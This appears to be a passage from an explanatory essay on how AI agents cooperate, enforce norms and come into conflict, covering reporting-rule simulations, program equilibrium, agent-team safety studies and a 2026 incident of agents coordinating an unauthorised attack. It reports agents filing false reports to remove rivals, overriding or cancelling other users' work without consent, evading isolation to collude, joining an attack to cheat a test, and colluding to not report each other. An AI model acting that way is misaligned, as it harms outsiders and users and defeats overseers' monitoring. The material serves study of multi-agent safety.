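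Half of the agents were misaligned. In the main version, Ye and Steinhardt trained these agents on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing or fishing. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely.

Under the simplest rule, a single report removed the accused agent. The misaligned agents broke the norms more often than the others. They also filed false reports to remove competitors, which nobody had trained them to do. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the rule removed honest agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. On the lake, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because one agent's overfishing harms all the others. When Ye and Steinhardt used agents whose prompts told them to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

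Having a small language model check each report helped, but a lying agent could try again. Removing any agent whose report failed the check stopped the repeated attempts, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

In the sturdier designs, each agent had a reputation for accurate reporting, equal to (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), where v was the number of accurate reports it had made and f the number of false ones. A newcomer started at 2/3. The platform added up the reputations of everyone who reported an agent and checked that agent once the total reached 2/3, so one newcomer's report was enough to trigger a check.

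A liar could still mix true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its reputation would be 12/23, or about 0.52. The last design therefore makes each false report count for more than the one before. Suppose the first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on. Ten false reports then count as 165, and the liar's reputation falls to 12/178, or about 0.07, so it would take ten such liars to trigger a check.

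The next table shows how accurately each rule removed violators when the misaligned agents were the ones trained on bad advice and insecure code. A score of 1 is no better than chance.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
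| Reputation with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt also tested three kinds of agents that misbehaved because of their prompts. The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and agent, and never scored below 1.77. Removing false reporters did best in several of the most hostile cases, but in one it was worse than chance.

These scores measure how well a rule identifies violators, not whether it deters them, since an agent may be removed without the threat of removal ever having changed its behaviour. The better designs also depend on a checker that does not compete. In Mohseni's model, sanctions fail once enough monitors are misaligned, and the same problem could arise here if the checker were one of the competing agents.

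### Programs that read each other

Memory and reputation need time to work, so neither can restrain an attacker in a single encounter. Programs that can read each other's code may be able to restrain each other without either.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose each side submits a program that reads the other side's program and then chooses a move. A's program holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise.

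If B submits an exact copy, both programs hold back and each side gets 3. If B instead submits a program that attacks, A's program attacks too, because B's program is no longer a copy, and B gets 1 rather than the 4 it would get if A held back. Any other change to the text would also provoke an attack, leaving B with 1 at most. A is in the same position, so neither side can gain by changing its program alone.

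In the ordinary game, attacking is better because A's choice cannot affect B's. Here, B's program reads A's before moving, so A's choice can affect B's. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair of programs a program equilibrium in 2004. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the exact-copy program to papers from 1984 and 1988. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

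The exact-copy rule breaks very easily. If two developers write the same rule in different programming languages, or one of them adds a comment, their programs will attack each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

FairBot is a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back against it. It holds back if it finds one and attacks otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by attacking it while it holds back.

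Two FairBots hold back when they meet, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be the statement that both hold back. If a proof of P exists, each program will find it and hold back, which makes P true. This reasoning works inside the proof system, so the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and hold back.

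The two programs need not look alike and can use somewhat different proof systems. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the approach to programs with limited resources, which can search only for proofs up to a certain length.

FairBot also holds back against a program that never attacks. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and propose PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would attack one that always attacks. PrudentBot holds back against itself and FairBot, but it attacks programs that always hold back. A program that would never retaliate may therefore not be safe, even among programs that can prove they will hold back.

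### What an opaque model can show

Today's AI agents are much harder to analyse than FairBot. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can use those numbers to prove what a model will do in a conflict. Two agents could check that they run on the same model, but different instructions could still make one of them attack. Each would also need to be sure that the other would run the code it had shown.

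Agents might still learn something about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that receive only a belief about their opponent, perhaps because they can question it or know which company made it. With no information, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and with full information the exact-copy argument applies. With partial information, greater transparency made more cooperation sustainable in the paper's experiments, and also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population.

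Imperfect inspection could be quite useful, as long as agents cannot easily learn to fool it. For example, suppose both sides use the exact-copy rule, copies always recognise each other, and a program that secretly attacks gets caught with probability s. The cheat averages 4(1 − s) + s, or 4 − 3s, so cheating brings no gain if s is at least 1/3. If each copy also mistakes the other for a stranger one time in ten, honest copies average 2.8, and s has to be at least 0.4.

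### When capable agents would still fight

Agents that could inspect each other and bind themselves to agreements would avoid two common causes of war, private information and the commitment problem. Even so, very capable agents might still fight each other.

AI agents might still fight if they became dangerous before they became good at making agreements. In an early race for power, an agent could be reluctant to reveal its code or limit its own options, because a rival might take advantage of either. Agents may also remain too hard to inspect, since more capable ones are usually more complicated.

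The ability to make binding commitments can even cause a war. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each irrevocably commits to taking at least 60 before learning what the other has done. Both commitments are credible, but no division can satisfy both. To avoid this, the agents would have needed a shared convention about how much to demand, which is again Schelling's problem of guessing what the other side will find obvious.

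Some agents might also want to harm their rivals. In the earlier bargaining example, each side would accept any share above 40 out of 100, its average payoff from war. Now suppose each side values a loss of 1 to its rival as much as a gain of 0.5 to itself. Each then insists on at least 46.7, and the range of acceptable splits shrinks from 20 units to under 7. If each values the rival's loss as highly as its own gain, no split is better than war for both, so better information and firmer promises cannot help.

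Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. Obedient agents could also start a fight that none of their owners wanted, for example by committing to a bargaining position too early. However, developers might be able to prevent spite, even in a model that was misaligned in other ways, by avoiding training that rewards harming rivals.

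### Duties that fall between agents

Agents on the same side may together break a norm that each would keep alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers running on the same model. In one task they wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching that many cases in the test would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

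Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 points for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's conduct alone, or in one team task, was therefore a poor guide to its conduct in another team task.

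Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they saw it harming patients. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but less in the news task. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

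The agents in these teams shared a goal, but those in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different user and had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The study compared these groups with a single coordinator that served every user. With a shared computing budget, groups of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result when they could talk to each other and 7 per cent when they could not. The coordinator achieved 64 per cent.

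Most of this was due to poor coordination rather than aggression. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. But GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so respecting other users' jobs may have lowered scores when nobody had the authority to set priorities.

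In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. At least one agent overrode another user's explicit request in about two-thirds to three-quarters of runs, depending on the model. The two Claude models also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs.

Simple rules often helped, but they had to fit the problem. Adding a leader improved the use of the computing budget. In the meal and trip tasks, letting only a leader confirm the order did no better than running the task again. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46 per cent for a plain rerun. Many of the apparent violations may therefore have begun when an agent acted before it knew what another user wanted.

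### Norms for breaking the rules together

Agents can also coordinate well for harmful ends. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages without permission, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR studied their messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

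The agents developed their own norms, such as marking who was responsible for a piece of work and using signals to ask others to wait or stop. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the "collective", occasionally under heavy pressure from agents acting as recruiters. The norms did not always work, and cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

Of 533 agents already active in the group when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused because it concluded that the activity was malicious.

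The 90 per cent figure covers only agents that had already chosen to take part in an unauthorised group, which most of those OpenAI launched never did, so it does not show that nine in ten AI agents would join any attack. Many were also copies of the same model, so their decisions were much less independent than those of 533 people would have been. But it is normal for AI agents to be copies of one model, so a weakness in one agent's inhibitions may appear in hundreds of others at the same time.

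Bicchieri's definition of a norm does not require the rule to be good. An agent that helps its peers because it expects them to help in return is following a norm, even if those peers are attacking someone else. Loyalty within a group can keep its members from harming each other without protecting outsiders. For example, AI systems might respect one another's property but ignore that of humans.

Loyalty between agents can also prevent enforcement. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents gained from the removal of a competitor, so they had a motive both to report real violations and to invent false ones. Agents that see each other as partners may report nothing. Duclaux and colleagues analyse this as a prisoner's dilemma between two AI systems that are meant to expose each other's misconduct. Each is tempted to report the other, but both do better if both stay silent than if both report.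 The people relying on the reports want the agents to report each other, but the transparency that could keep the peace between rival agents makes it easier for these agents to stay silent.
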